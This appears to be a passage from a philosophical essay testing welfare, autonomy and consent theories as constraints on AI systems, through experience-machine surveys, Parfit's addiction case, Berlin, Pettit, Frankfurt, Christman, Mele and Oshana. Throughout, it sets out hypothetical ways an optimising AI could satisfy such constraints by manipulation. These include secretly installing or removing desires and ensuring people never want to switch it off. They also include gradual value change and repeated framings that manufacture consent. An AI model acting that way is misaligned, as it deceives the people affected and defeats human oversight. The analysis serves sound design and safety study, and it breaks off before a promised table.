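Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the original story to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. Their written reasons gave Nozick less support. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Another 9% thought that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a good reason for a hedonist to stay out.

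The philosopher Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question in a 2010 study, which asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now unplug. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose to unplug. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, students split evenly between unplugging and staying. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the prison figure, 13%, as though it were the result for the reversed machine in general. The even split over Monaco is much harder for Nozick to explain than the prison result, because people have an obvious reason to avoid prison.

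De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates the bias with an experiment in which students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random. When the experimenters offered a free swap, only about 10% accepted, although far more must have received the gift they liked less. Many people likewise keep the life they know, whether it is real, as in Nozick's story, or simulated, as in De Brigard's. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that they may also be averse to risk.

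Weijers tried to write a story without this bias. In it, a stranger named Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently. Of roughly 80 students, 54.5% thought he should choose the machine.

Status quo bias accounts for only part of this large change from 16%. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) breaks the shift into stages. Removing distracting features from Nozick's story raised acceptance by 16 percentage points, and asking about a stranger raised it by another 12. Dividing the stranger's past between machine and reality, the change aimed at the status quo, added 12 more. Nearly half the students still chose reality for Boris, even though he had been much happier in the machine.

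Basil Smith, another philosopher who ran such surveys, replied that wanting things to stay the same need not be a bias. Someone who leaves her familiar life loses particular people and places, and she may have good reason to value them. Weijers tested something close to this with American adults recruited online. Of 140 who considered a cleaned-up version of Nozick's machine, 42% thought they should accept. Of another 101, who read the same story but were also told that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, 68% thought they should accept. Weijers concludes that people matter more to us than reality does. But Nozick could fairly reply that real relationships are a large part of what he meant by contact with reality, so we should expect reality to lose much of its appeal when everyone has left.

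Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Boris's two futures differ in pleasure as well as reality. A person might think reality is good for him but a lot of pleasure is better. De Brigard's results fit this view, since far more people wanted to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

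The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland gave people no way to answer that the two lives were equally good. He replies, convincingly, that people who were indifferent should have split about evenly, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A more serious worry, which applies to every comparison of this kind, is that nobody can be certain hedonism is true. When the two lives are equally pleasant, even someone who largely believes in hedonism has reason to choose reality in case hedonism is false, since doing so gives up no pleasure. But most of Rowland's respondents explained that reality matters in itself, which doesn't sound like hedging.

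In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 29% of people chose a life of pleasure from a machine, but 53% chose one from a pill. The pill is arguably a different case, because someone who takes it still sees the world and lives in it, and only her moods stop fitting her circumstances. An optimiser could probably imitate the pill more easily than the machine.

Most people seem to care somewhat whether their experiences are real, though many would give up reality for enough pleasure. This doesn't refute hedonism, but a welfare constraint based on hedonism would let an AI system put everyone in the experience machine, including people who had thought about it and refused.

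### Desires made to be satisfied

A desire theory seems to offer better protection, but only to people who want contact with reality. A woman who wants to see more of her brother does not see him in the tank, whatever she experiences there, so her desire goes unmet. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who want to plug in would be better off inside by the same standard. An optimiser could therefore justify putting someone in the tank by first making them want it.

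Derek Parfit describes the general problem in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He offers to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. You never will, because Parfit will supply the drug for the rest of your life. You will otherwise spend your days as you do now.

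A *summative* desire theory adds up the satisfied desires in a life, giving more weight to stronger ones, and subtracts the unmet ones. Suppose each morning's desire for the injection has a strength of 10, and your initial wish never to become an addict has a strength of 500. Becoming an addict subtracts 500 points. The daily injections make up for that in 50 days, and over forty years they add about 146,000 points. If the theory subtracted the 500 points every day, the addiction would make your life much worse, but only while you still minded it.

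Hardly anyone would welcome the offer of addiction. Parfit thought a better theory would count only *global* desires, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, so on this theory the injections make you worse off, even if they satisfy your desire every morning. The theory also lets a person prefer fifty excellent years to an endless life that is barely worth living, whereas adding up satisfied desires would eventually favour the endless life.

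The global standard works in this example because Parfit adds a craving without changing your view of your own life. A system that could install the craving might be able to change that view too. After some months of conversation with it, you might treasure the morning injection as a ritual and prefer a life that includes it. If your welfare depends on the global desires you have now, the theory implies that the injections are good for you. If it depends on the ones you had before, a defender of the theory has to explain why they should still count after you have changed your mind. The same question arises without any drug in Parfit's example of a man who wants to be a poet when he is young but no longer wants to write poetry when he is older.

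The philosopher Christoph Fehige deals with the drug differently. In his view, which he calls *antifrustrationism*, frustrated desires make things worse, but having a satisfied desire is no better or worse than not having the desire at all. In one of his examples, someone paints the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has an extra satisfied desire, but it is hard to believe that this benefits her.

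Antifrustrationism scores an outcome at zero minus the total strength of the frustrated desires in it. Supplying an addict adds nothing to the score, and neither does filling the universe with contented digital minds, so there is no reward for installing easy desires. But the system can bring the woman with four unmet ambitions to zero either by satisfying the ambitions or by removing them, and antifrustrationism ranks the results equally. If she also wants to keep her ambitions, removing them frustrates that desire, unless the system removes it first.

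An empty world scores zero too. People's wish to go on living counts against killing them only while they have it. Fehige said that we are obliged to satisfy people who have preferences, but not to create satisfied people. As a ranking of outcomes, his view gives no weight to how a frustration ended, even though his statement sounds like an instruction to give the woman what she wants.

### Informed desires and objective lists

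A theory of welfare that counts only well-informed desires is good at excluding desires based on false beliefs. For example, a woman who learned that a machine had written the letters she thought were from her brother would not want more of them. The theory is less good at excluding cravings, because an addict who knows everything about her drug still wants it.

The philosopher Peter Railton suggested asking what a fully informed version of you would want for you as you actually are. That adviser might well want you to be free of the craving. But the adviser has your character, with more information added. If a system removed an ambition so thoroughly that no fact could revive it, the adviser would lack the ambition too.

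It is also uncertain whether well-informed people would refuse the tank. According to Silverstein, Richard Brandt defined what is good for someone as what she would desire if she were fully and vividly informed, and then argued that only happiness qualifies. If Brandt was right, an informed-desire theory would approve of the same interventions as hedonism. The surveys are some evidence against his view, though no survey can fully inform its respondents.

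If an objective-list theory includes knowledge and friendship on its list, a deceived life is worse even for someone who enjoys it and would choose it again, so the theory doesn't need to predict what anyone would want. Nozick's later claim that reality is important whether or not we desire it points towards this kind of theory. He supported the claim by asking what we would wish for our children. Few of us would want a daughter to live a happy life in which critics only pretended to admire her work, her partner had secret affairs and her children detested her.

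However, a list may override what people want. In the 2019 survey, 42% of those offered the machine thought they should take it. If the list gave enough weight to contact with reality, a system under a welfare constraint would have to keep them out for their own good. This would be cruel to someone in constant pain, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that it seems reasonable for such a person to plug in. A list that includes pleasure could let them in, but somebody would then have to decide how much pleasure makes up for how much lost contact with reality, and people in the surveys disagree about that. Nussbaum's list of capabilities partly avoids overriding people's wishes, because it guarantees opportunities that they may decline.

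Parfit ended his appendix by suggesting a combination of these theories. Perhaps what is good for someone is to engage in worthwhile activities and to want to do so, and neither has much value alone. On this *hybrid* theory, the drug doesn't make anyone better off, since injections are not worthwhile, and neither does bliss about nothing in particular. But the theory gives a system a new reason to install desires for worthwhile activities. If a bored student already spends her days learning chemistry, the system can make her better off by secretly giving her a passion for it.

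### Four interventions compared

Suppose a system can do one of four things to a woman without her knowledge. It can keep her blissful, as the pill does, without changing her beliefs. It can give her a comforting false belief, for example that her brother writes to her. It can install Parfit's craving and supply the drug for life. Or it can painlessly remove an ambition she has not achieved.

In the table, "rewarded" means the theory counts her as better off, so the system could use the intervention to reach a minimum standard of welfare. "Allowed" means the theory counts her as neither better nor worse off, and "blocked" means it counts her as worse off.

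| Theory | Induced bliss | Comforting false belief | Installed desire | Removed desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Rewarded: she feels better | Rewarded if she never finds out | Allowed: the drug is neither pleasant nor painful | Rewarded if the unmet want was painful, otherwise allowed |
| Summative desire | Rewarded if she wants bliss, blocked if she wants to avoid it | Blocked if she wants the truth, otherwise allowed | Rewarded: it satisfies a strong desire every day | Rewarded if unmet desires subtract, otherwise allowed |
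| Global desire | Depends on which life she prefers | Blocked if she prefers an undeceived life | Blocked by her old view of her life, unless the system changes that too | Blocked by her old view of her life, unless the system changes that too |
| Antifrustrationism | Rewarded if she already wanted bliss, blocked if she wants to avoid it | Blocked if she wants the truth, otherwise allowed | Allowed, unless she minds being an addict | Rewarded: one frustration fewer |
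| Informed desire | Rewarded if Brandt is right, otherwise depends on what she would want | Blocked if she would want the truth | Blocked if her informed self would not want the craving for her | Allowed if no information would revive the want |
| Objective list | Rewarded if pleasure is listed and she keeps the other goods | Blocked if knowledge is listed | Allowed if it costs her nothing on the list | Allowed, unless the want is part of a good such as friendship |
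| Hybrid | Allowed: the bliss is not about anything worthwhile | Blocked if it costs her knowledge that she values | Allowed: the injections are not worthwhile | Allowed: she had not yet achieved anything by it |

Every theory except hedonism gives some protection against the false belief, at least for people who care about the truth. Removing the ambition is the hardest change to block, because an ambition she had not achieved was contributing little or nothing to her score. She lost the chance of achieving it, and to count that loss, a constraint would have to compare her with the woman she would otherwise have become. If she would have finished her degree, she then comes out worse off on the objective list for having given it up. But the designers would need a reliable forecast of a life that never happened, and if she would have failed the degree anyway, removing the ambition still counts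 as no loss.

### When the system can change the answer

Nozick asks his reader whether she would plug into the experience machine, and takes her answer as evidence about what is good for her. An optimiser that needs her to say yes can also try to change her answer.

The experiments suggest that it might not take much to get people to accept the machine. Acceptance rose sharply when researchers rewrote the story, replaced the machine with a pill, or added that friends and family had already plugged in. People facing a real tank might behave differently from people answering a survey. But the researchers gave everyone the same few paragraphs, whereas a system could look for the version each person would accept. It could also persuade a person's friends to plug in first, so that the story about them would be true.

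It could also put people in the machine first and ask them later whether they want to stay. Many might say yes, since half of De Brigard's respondents would have stayed in a machine rather than leave it for a rich life in Monaco. The original story gives the customer at least ten minutes outside every two years, but this is a weak safeguard because by then the machine is the life she knows, and any status quo bias favours going back.

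Nozick was sure that nobody would use the transformation machine to become the person she wished to be and then plug into the experience machine. In his example, she chooses her own transformation. If an AI system chose it instead, the system could make her long for the experience machine and only then ask whether she wanted to plug in. She would sincerely say yes, and plugging in would be good for her by the standard of the desires she would have by then. Whether her yes would give the system permission is a separate question about consent.

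Nozick claimed that reality is important whether or not we desire it. If that is true, it would remain true even if an AI system changed our desires. But Nozick defended the claim by appealing to what his readers would want for themselves and their children. If a system had already shaped those wants, neither the readers' agreement nor their disagreement would be evidence about whether the claim is true.

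## The contented slave: whether freedom can be had by wanting less

Theories of welfare give little protection to a woman whose ambitions a system has quietly removed, so a designer may turn to the autonomy constraint and require the system to leave her free. On the most familiar definition, people are free to the extent that nobody stops them from doing what they want, so their freedom also depends on what they want. A slave who wants nothing that his master forbids would count as perfectly free, and a master could make all his slaves free in this sense by training them to want less.

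### Berlin and the inner citadel

In his 1958 Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative liberty, which is not being prevented by other people from acting, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. He thought the ideal of self-mastery could lead people to seek freedom by giving up their desires. If a tyrant threatens to take a man's property, imprison him or kill the people he loves, the man can protect himself by ceasing to care about any of these things, since the tyrant then has nothing to threaten him with. Berlin called this a retreat to the "inner citadel" and compared it to treating a leg wound by cutting off the leg. He found the idea among Stoics, ascetics and Buddhist sages, and suspected that it spreads when public life has gone badly, as it had in the German states after the Thirty Years War.

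Berlin allowed that giving up desires others can thwart may bring serenity and spiritual strength, but he thought it was a grand version of sour grapes and did not increase liberty. If freedom meant having no desire that anyone could thwart, the surest way to get it would be to die. He compared giving up such desires to locking oneself indoors to escape an enemy, which may leave a man freer than if he had been captured, but hardly freer than if he had beaten the enemy.

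Berlin used the same reasoning against defining negative liberty as the ability to do what one wishes, a definition he attributed to John Stuart Mill. If a tyrant or "hidden persuader" conditions his subjects to drop their original wishes and embrace the life he has designed for them, then by this definition he has liberated them. They may well feel free, as the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, once a slave, felt freer than his master. Berlin thought the tyrant had created the opposite of political freedom.

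Berlin's own lecture had described liberty much as Mill had, as the absence of obstacles to a person's desires. In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), he conceded that on this account one could increase freedom just as well by eliminating desires as by satisfying them. He corrected the definition to cover obstacles to the choices a person might make, as well as to those she wants to make. He compared options to doors, and held that a person's freedom depends on which doors are open and how wide, whether or not she cares to go through them.

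Measuring freedom by the options open to a person handles the crude case, because conditioning a prisoner does not unlock his cell. But someone still has to decide how much each option matters, since a wide choice of breakfast cereals does not make up for losing the vote. In a footnote to the lecture, Berlin listed the things on which the extent of a person's freedom seemed to him to depend, including how important the options are in her plan of life and how much her society values them. If a ruler closes the town council after persuading everyone that councils are tedious, then by those two criteria he has reduced their freedom less than if they still cared about the council.

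### From open doors to doorkeepers

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011) that anyone who accepts Berlin's correction should go further. He starts with Thomas Hobbes's example of a man wondering whether to play tennis when the door of the court is shut. Hobbes held that the door does not impede the man until he wants to play. On this view, freedom is *non-frustration*, which requires only that the option a person prefers be open. Pettit reconstructs Berlin's objection as an argument about adaptation.

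1. Suppose that non-frustration is enough for freedom.
2. A prisoner who would rather live outside is then unfree.
3. If he preferred to live in prison, he would be free.
4. So he can make himself free by adapting his preference, while the walls and the locks stay as they are.
5. This is absurd, so freedom requires more than non-frustration.

Berlin's answer was *non-interference*, which requires that nobody block any of the options, including those the person does not want. Pettit replies with a parallel argument about ingratiation. In his example, a warden can open or shut the prison door as he pleases, and is inclined to keep it shut. The prisoner is unfree, so he flatters the warden until he is allowed to come and go. Nobody interferes with him any more, so if non-interference were enough, he would have made himself free by flattery. Pettit finds this as absurd as the first result, because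 the prisoner still needs the warden's permission to come and go. He concludes that freedom requires *non-domination*, which means that the doors are open and nobody has unchecked power to close them. A slave with a kind master is therefore unfree, even if the master never gives him an order.

The first argument is very hard to resist, but the second is weaker. A prisoner who adapts his preference changes nothing outside his head, but one who flatters the warden into opening the door has surely gained some freedom, however humiliating and precarious it is.

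Those who define freedom as non-interference can also explain much of what is still wrong with the prisoner's situation. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who hold that freedom is purely negative, measure it by the combinations of actions open to a person as well as the single actions. The prisoner can insult the warden or walk out, but he cannot insult the warden and then walk out. He is less free than someone without a warden because of what this warden would do if the prisoner stopped flattering him. Jonah Goldwater similarly argues that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference.

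These replies work as long as the warden's goodwill is conditional. They apply less well to a master so devoted that he would never interfere, whatever his slave said or did. A defender of non-interference has to call that slave free, at least in relation to this master, whereas Pettit has to call him unfree because of interference that will certainly never happen. The ingratiation argument cannot settle this disagreement, because it assumes the point in dispute, that being at someone's mercy is a loss of freedom.

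A constraint based on non-interference would let a powerful AI system keep the power to remove any of people's options, provided it was unlikely to use that power. A constraint based on non-domination would forbid the system to hold such power unless people could check it, and neither their contentment nor the system's kindness would count as a substitute. But if voters can switch the system off and it has made sure that they will never want to, the check does nothing. Pettit would object to this, since in *Republicanism* (1997) he counted the deceptive or non-rational shaping of beliefs and desires as interference. A designer would then need a criterion for non-rational shaping, and an account of who holds power does not provide one.

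### Three people who approve of their lives

Theories of personal autonomy address that problem by explaining what makes a person's wants her own. Philosophers test these theories on cases of people who seem to lack autonomy even though they approve of how they live.

In *Servility and self-respect* (1973), Thomas Hill described a deferential wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. She rarely forms interests or values of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy and proud to serve him. Hill thought there was something morally defective in this, but he also saw that if she sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else seems to have a right to complain. He argued, and restated in *Self-respect reconsidered*, that such a person lacks self-respect, either because she does not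 know she has equal rights or because she values them too little.

Michael Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, asks whether a wife who defers to her husband is autonomous. To make the question harder, he assumes that her husband does not threaten her, that she has good alternatives, and that she would defer to him even if she had better ones. Garnett concedes that this is unrealistic, since many women in unequal marriages are making the best of bad options. But their problem is their options, and he wants to know whether anything is wrong when a woman has good options and defers only because of what she has come to value.

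The willing slave is a man who thinks it over, agrees to become another man's property and never regrets it. In *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, Mary Barbara Walsh asks how a concept of autonomy based on choice can explain the choice not to choose.

In the third case, from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. After ordinary persuasion fails, he hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values during the night and implant Ann's. Beth wakes up eager to get to the office. On reflection, she approves of her new life as fully as Ann approves of hers.

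### Approval of one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people, unlike other animals, have *second-order desires*, which are desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants the craving not to move him to act, while a willing addict is glad to have the craving. Frankfurt held that a person acts of his own free will when he is moved by the desire he wants to be moved by. Taylor Cyr calls this a "structuralist" account because it depends only on how the person's psychology is arranged when he acts.

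All three people meet the condition of wanting to have the desires they act on. The deferential wife wants to please her husband and wants to be the kind of wife who does. The slave is glad that he wants to obey. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) makes the same point with a version of Beth who has been manipulated into wanting to study and who also wants to want to study. Under this condition, then, a system that installs a desire in someone can make it count as her own by also installing a desire to have it.

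Frankfurt accepted this. He thought that if a person identifies with what moves him, it does not matter how he came to do so. This view of responsibility is consistent and has some appeal, since nobody chooses the upbringing that first shaped his values. But a constraint based on it would not protect Beth.

Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar theory in the 1970s, added a requirement of *procedural independence*. A person must approve of her desires, and that approval must not come from influences such as hypnosis, manipulation or subliminal suggestion. Beth now fails the test, but the willing slave may still pass. Dworkin said that a person could define himself as a slave, endorse his wish to obey and be autonomous in doing so.

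A designer applying Dworkin's requirement has to distinguish influences that spoil approval from those that help a person reflect, such as education. Dworkin gave examples of each but no general rule. A system designed to get Beth to approve of longer hours could therefore avoid hypnosis and instead send her biographies of great philosophers, which could pass for education.

### Where the desire came from

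Ann and Beth now have the same values and approve of them in the same way, so a theory based only on their present minds cannot distinguish them. Steven Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, concludes that a theory of autonomy must include a history condition. He considers the reply that Beth has lost the ability to reflect critically on her values, but the brainwashers need not remove that ability. They can make the new values so central to how she judges everything else that she rarely has reason to question them.

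John Christman's 1991 theory is one such history condition. Under it, a desire is autonomous if the person approved of the process that produced it, or would have approved if she had attended to it, as long as her approval did not come from a lack of rationality or self-awareness. The old Beth would have been horrified by the dean's plan, so Beth's new values are not autonomous. The deferential wife's desires are autonomous if she would have approved of her upbringing while it was going on.

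A system could pass this test by changing someone gradually. Suppose Beth works six hours a day, and the system persuades her to add fifteen minutes each week, always with a sensible reason. After 24 weeks she works twelve hours. She approved of every step, but by the last one she had already been through 23 others, and she would have refused the whole plan at the start. To rule this out, the test would have to require that her original self approve of the total change. Many ordinary lives would then fail it too, since plenty of people are happy at fifty to have become someone who would have appalled them at twenty.

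Christman later replaced this test with another, on which a desire is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after sustained critical reflection on how she came to have it. Weimer objects that her present mind determines her reaction, so the theory has the same trouble with psychological twins. But the twins would be reflecting on different histories, Beth on a night of brainwashing and Ann on a normal career, so Beth might be appalled where Ann is content. Still, Beth now values philosophy above nearly everything, and she might be grateful to the dean. If she is not, the brainwashers can then make her disposed to approve of her own history.

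Mele counts someone as compelled to have a value if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, and that bypassing has left her practically unable to shed it. These capacities include assessing and revising one's values. Beth is compelled on this test however grateful she is, because the result doesn't depend on her opinion.

Mele also saw that a desire with a good history may not be autonomous. An addiction specialist called Alice decides, after careful thought, to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience from inside. Later she judges that the experiment is too dangerous and wants to stop, but she can't. She developed the desire autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously. Mele therefore suggested also requiring that a person either be able to shed the desire or not rationally judge it best to do so. An optimiser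 could meet the second half of this condition while leaving Alice addicted for life, provided she never came to think that she should stop. Weimer notes that Mele omitted the condition from his full theory.

The ban on bypassing is probably the strongest safeguard in these history conditions, but a system can get round it. It can work through a person's capacities instead of around them, as in the evening conversations in which a woman was talked out of four of her ambitions. It can also remove values without implanting any, so that the person acquired all their remaining values normally. Or it can create a mind that is already content to serve, which bypasses nothing because the new mind had no earlier capacities to bypass. In 2025 Mele returned to the related question of whether "instant agents", imaginary beings who come into existence as adults with no past, can be responsible for what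 they do.

### The plastic self and the need for other people

Garnett thinks the trouble with these theories comes from the idea of self-rule. If autonomy means that a person's true self governs her, we need to know what belongs to that self. Modern theories define it by the structure or history of her attitudes, to avoid positing a hidden self apart from her actual psychology. But human psychology is so flexible that almost any attitude, including a wish to obey, can occupy the right place in the structure. Garnett calls this the problem of the plastic self, and an optimiser would exploit the same flexibility.

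The alternative is a content condition. On one possible version, the deferential wife lacks autonomy because her beliefs about a wife's duties are false. Garnett replies that whether her beliefs are true is a separate question from whether she is autonomous. Someone who believes he ought to sell himself into servitude tomorrow may have a terrible belief, but that alone doesn't show that he isn't governing himself today.

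Marina Oshana argues that autonomy requires more than command over one's motives. A person must also stand in the right relations to other people, with a real range of options and enough security that others cannot interfere with her arbitrarily. Whatever his history, and even if he approves of his condition, the willing slave is not autonomous, because his master decides how he will live. No change to his desires could make him autonomous, so Oshana's theory is much harder to satisfy by rewriting minds than Frankfurt's or Christman's.

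However, the deferential wife in Garnett's version may meet Oshana's external conditions. She has money, a vote and good alternatives, and her husband has no power to coerce her. If she lacks autonomy, the reason must lie in her attitude to him. Garnett proposes that she has a disposition of *practical deference*, which means that she treats the mere fact that her husband wants something as an especially weighty reason to bring it about, whatever it is. A robber's threat gives his victim the same kind of reason, because she would have an equally strong reason to stand on one leg if he demanded that instead of her money. The wife defers to her husband without being threatened. On this view, she can lack autonomy without having a false self or false beliefs, because she has put herself under another person's rule.

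Garnett separates this from trusting an expert. Suppose a doctor recommends medicine X, and her patient then sees an email from her admitting that X will harm him and that medicine Y would be best. If he still defers to her expertise, he will take Y, because he was relying on her judgement, not her wishes. A capable AI system would hardly need people to obey its wishes, because it could encourage them to rely on its judgement about what is good for them and then recommend whatever suited its objective. Garnett says that deferring to someone's judgement can also undermine autonomy, but he leaves the explanation to a theory of testimony.

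Deference does not explain Beth either, since she works late for the sake of philosophy and may not care what the dean wants. Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, argues that a social kind of freedom explains what is wrong with both ordinary indoctrination and fanciful cases of manipulation. If so, Beth's problem would be her relation to the dean, which studying her mind alone would not reveal.

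### When the test overrules the person

Theories that judge people's values or relationships risk denying the agency of anyone who deliberately chooses a subordinate life. Oshana concludes that a woman under the Taliban who accepts extreme dependence out of religious conviction is not autonomous. Andrea Westlund, who thinks autonomy depends on being ready to answer for one's commitments when others question them, concludes that the same woman is autonomous. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* examines their disagreement and warns that Western writers have wildly exaggerated the oppression of Islamist women.

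Khader (2020) finds that feminist philosophers disagree just as sharply about a wife who believes, on reflection, that wives should be submissive. They also disagree about people who resist oppression. Some consider a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement a model of autonomy, while others consider her a central example of its loss, because oppression still limits how far she can direct her life. Khader concludes that appeals to intuition cannot show that oppression by itself removes autonomy. This should worry anyone who hopes to program a system with the correct verdicts, since there is no agreement on what they are.

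Accounts of autonomy also risk making it too solitary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* reports that feminist critics doubt whether self-sufficiency is worth promoting. Garnett tries to avoid this problem with the example of a doting wife who puts her husband's interests far above her own but will defy his wishes for his own good, for instance by refusing to support his smoking. He argues that she does not lack autonomy, because if she did, so would a couple who doted on each other equally and the devoted parent of a baby.

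Berlin had already distinguished forcing a man to do something for his own good from claiming that he has really chosen it because his "real" self would choose it. In Berlin's account, a ruler who makes that claim can ignore what people say they want and still call them free. An AI system that must protect autonomy, and that applies a content condition, could treat the deferential wife the same way. It might decide that her preferences were not her own, break up her marriage despite her pleas to stop, and record a gain in autonomy.

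Garnett proposes a compromise: the wife may autonomously choose a life in which she has less autonomy. Others can then criticise the life without dismissing her choice. This view is more respectful of her than Oshana's theory, and it still explains why her situation seems troubling. But it depends heavily on the moment when she chose, and so on the conditions under which her consent was valid.

The table applies each theory to the three cases and gives a change that would make someone count as free or autonomous.

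| Theory | Deferential wife | Willing slave | Beth | Change that would satisfy the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pettit | Free if her husband has no unchecked power over her | Unfree | Unfree while the dean can do it again | Give people a check on the system, and make sure they never want to use it |
| Frankfurt | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | Install a desire, and a second desire to have it |
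| Dworkin | Depends on how she came to approve | Depends on how he came to approve | Not autonomous | Win approval by means that pass for education |
| Christman, 1991 | Autonomous if she would have approved of her upbringing | Autonomous if he approved of how he came to want it | Not autonomous | Change values in steps small enough to approve one at a time |
| Christman, later | Autonomous unless her history would alienate her | Autonomous unless his history would alienate him | Depends on how she would take the news | Install a disposition to approve of one's own history |
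| Mele | Autonomous unless her upbringing bypassed her control | Autonomous unless something bypassed his control | Not autonomous | Work through the person's reasoning, or create a mind that is content from the start |
| Oshana | Not autonomous if her husband has power over her | Not autonomous | Not autonomous while the dean has such power | Remove the outward power, and cultivate deference |

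## Manufactured consent: when a yes does not authorise

Consent makes an act permissible when it would otherwise wrong someone. For example, a surgeon may cut into a patient who has agreed to the operation. If an autonomy constraint requires consent, an optimiser has a reason to produce agreement wherever its plans need it. But advice and requests also influence what people agree to, so influence alone cannot invalidate consent.

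### What a valid yes needs

The rules for consent are most developed in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes valid consent as competent, informed and voluntary. A competent patient has the capacity to make the decision. She is informed if the doctor has told her what she needs to know and she has understood it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that understanding is necessary because competence and voluntariness are not enough if a person doesn't know what she is authorising. Voluntariness rules out coercion, which most philosophers define, roughly, as threatening to make someone seriously worse off than she is or should be unless she agrees.

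These conditions mostly concern the moment of decision. Doctors can rarely choose what their patients value, so medical rules contain little about where a patient's reasons for agreeing came from.

The phrase "manufactured consent" comes from politics, where leaders and publicists try to influence what people want. In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann described the "manufacture of consent" as an old art that psychology and modern communications had greatly improved. Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, defended the practice in his essay *The Engineering of Consent* (1947) as part of the democratic freedom to persuade. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky took up Lippmann's phrase and argued that American news media build support for powerful interests without a central censor, because owners, advertisers and official sources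 all affect which stories reach the public. If they are right, the choice of which stories to publish can produce consent on a large scale even when few people lie.

### Six ways to get a yes

One of the woman's unmet ambitions is to win a seat on the town council. Suppose the system is not allowed to change that ambition without her consent, so it needs her to agree to a series of conversations that will make her lose the ambition.

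It could lie, for example by telling her that candidates must pay a deposit she cannot afford. The information condition would then fail. The usual explanation is that false beliefs reduce her autonomy, but Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that neither false belief nor ignorance reduces autonomy. If he is right, the lie must invalidate her consent for another reason, perhaps that consent rules also exist to protect people from deceit.

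The system could tell her only true things, such as how late the meetings run and how much abuse councillors receive. Whether the information condition fails then depends on what the system had to disclose. The law has three standards for what doctors must disclose: what the profession customarily mentions, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and what this particular patient would find relevant given her values. Under the third standard, the system would have to mention that councillors decide the future of the library she loves. But it could put this on page forty of a form, where she might not understand it because long forms are hard to follow. It could also make her care less about the library first, so that the standard might no longer require it to mention the library at all.

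The AI could deliberately ask her after a bad day and describe the course as a rest. This doesn't clearly breach any condition for valid consent, because she knows the facts, nobody has threatened her, and tired people are still competent. The level of competence that doctors require may rise with the stakes, which might protect her on the evenings when she is most tired.

The system could narrow her alternatives. If it says it will stop arranging visits to her brother unless she agrees, it is threatening her, and her consent is not voluntary. But having few options doesn't by itself make consent involuntary, because a very sick patient can consent to an unpleasant drug when the only alternative is death. One proposal is that consent is involuntary only when the offer itself unfairly reduces a person's options. A system could get round this test by removing the options long before it makes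 the offer. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues more convincingly that people often consent to one thing rather than another. The woman may consent to the course rather than to loneliness without consenting to a life in which those are her only choices.

It could make her dependent. A close parallel in medicine is a doctor asking her own patient to join a study when the patient fears that her care will suffer if she declines. If the fear is well founded, or the doctor encouraged it, medical ethicists normally treat the consent as invalid. Many do so even when the doctor did nothing to cause the fear, because doctors have so much more power than their patients. But a dependent person may also agree out of affection. If the woman agrees because she trusts the system and would hate to disappoint it, she is not responding to a threat, and all three conditions may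 hold.

Or it could make her want the course before mentioning it. She is then competent, knows exactly what the course will do and would be disappointed not to get it, so every condition holds. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a human version. You offer a visitor an ornament because you always want others to have what they want, a habit you formed because your family punished you for wanting things for yourself. Pettigrew thinks it is still wrong for the visitor to take the ornament, though perhaps less wrong than if you had never offered it.

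### Ten framings

Choosing the right words is a much more effective way to get agreement when the system can keep asking. Suppose each framing has a 20% chance of winning the woman's agreement, independently of the others. If the system tries ten framings, the chance that she refuses them all is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The system therefore has about an 89% chance of getting at least one yes without lying.

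Assuming that each answer is independent tends to overstate how often repeated requests get a yes, since someone who has refused nine times probably means it. The table compares this assumption with a case where half of people never agree and the other half agree 40% of the time, which gives the same 20% agreement rate on the first request.

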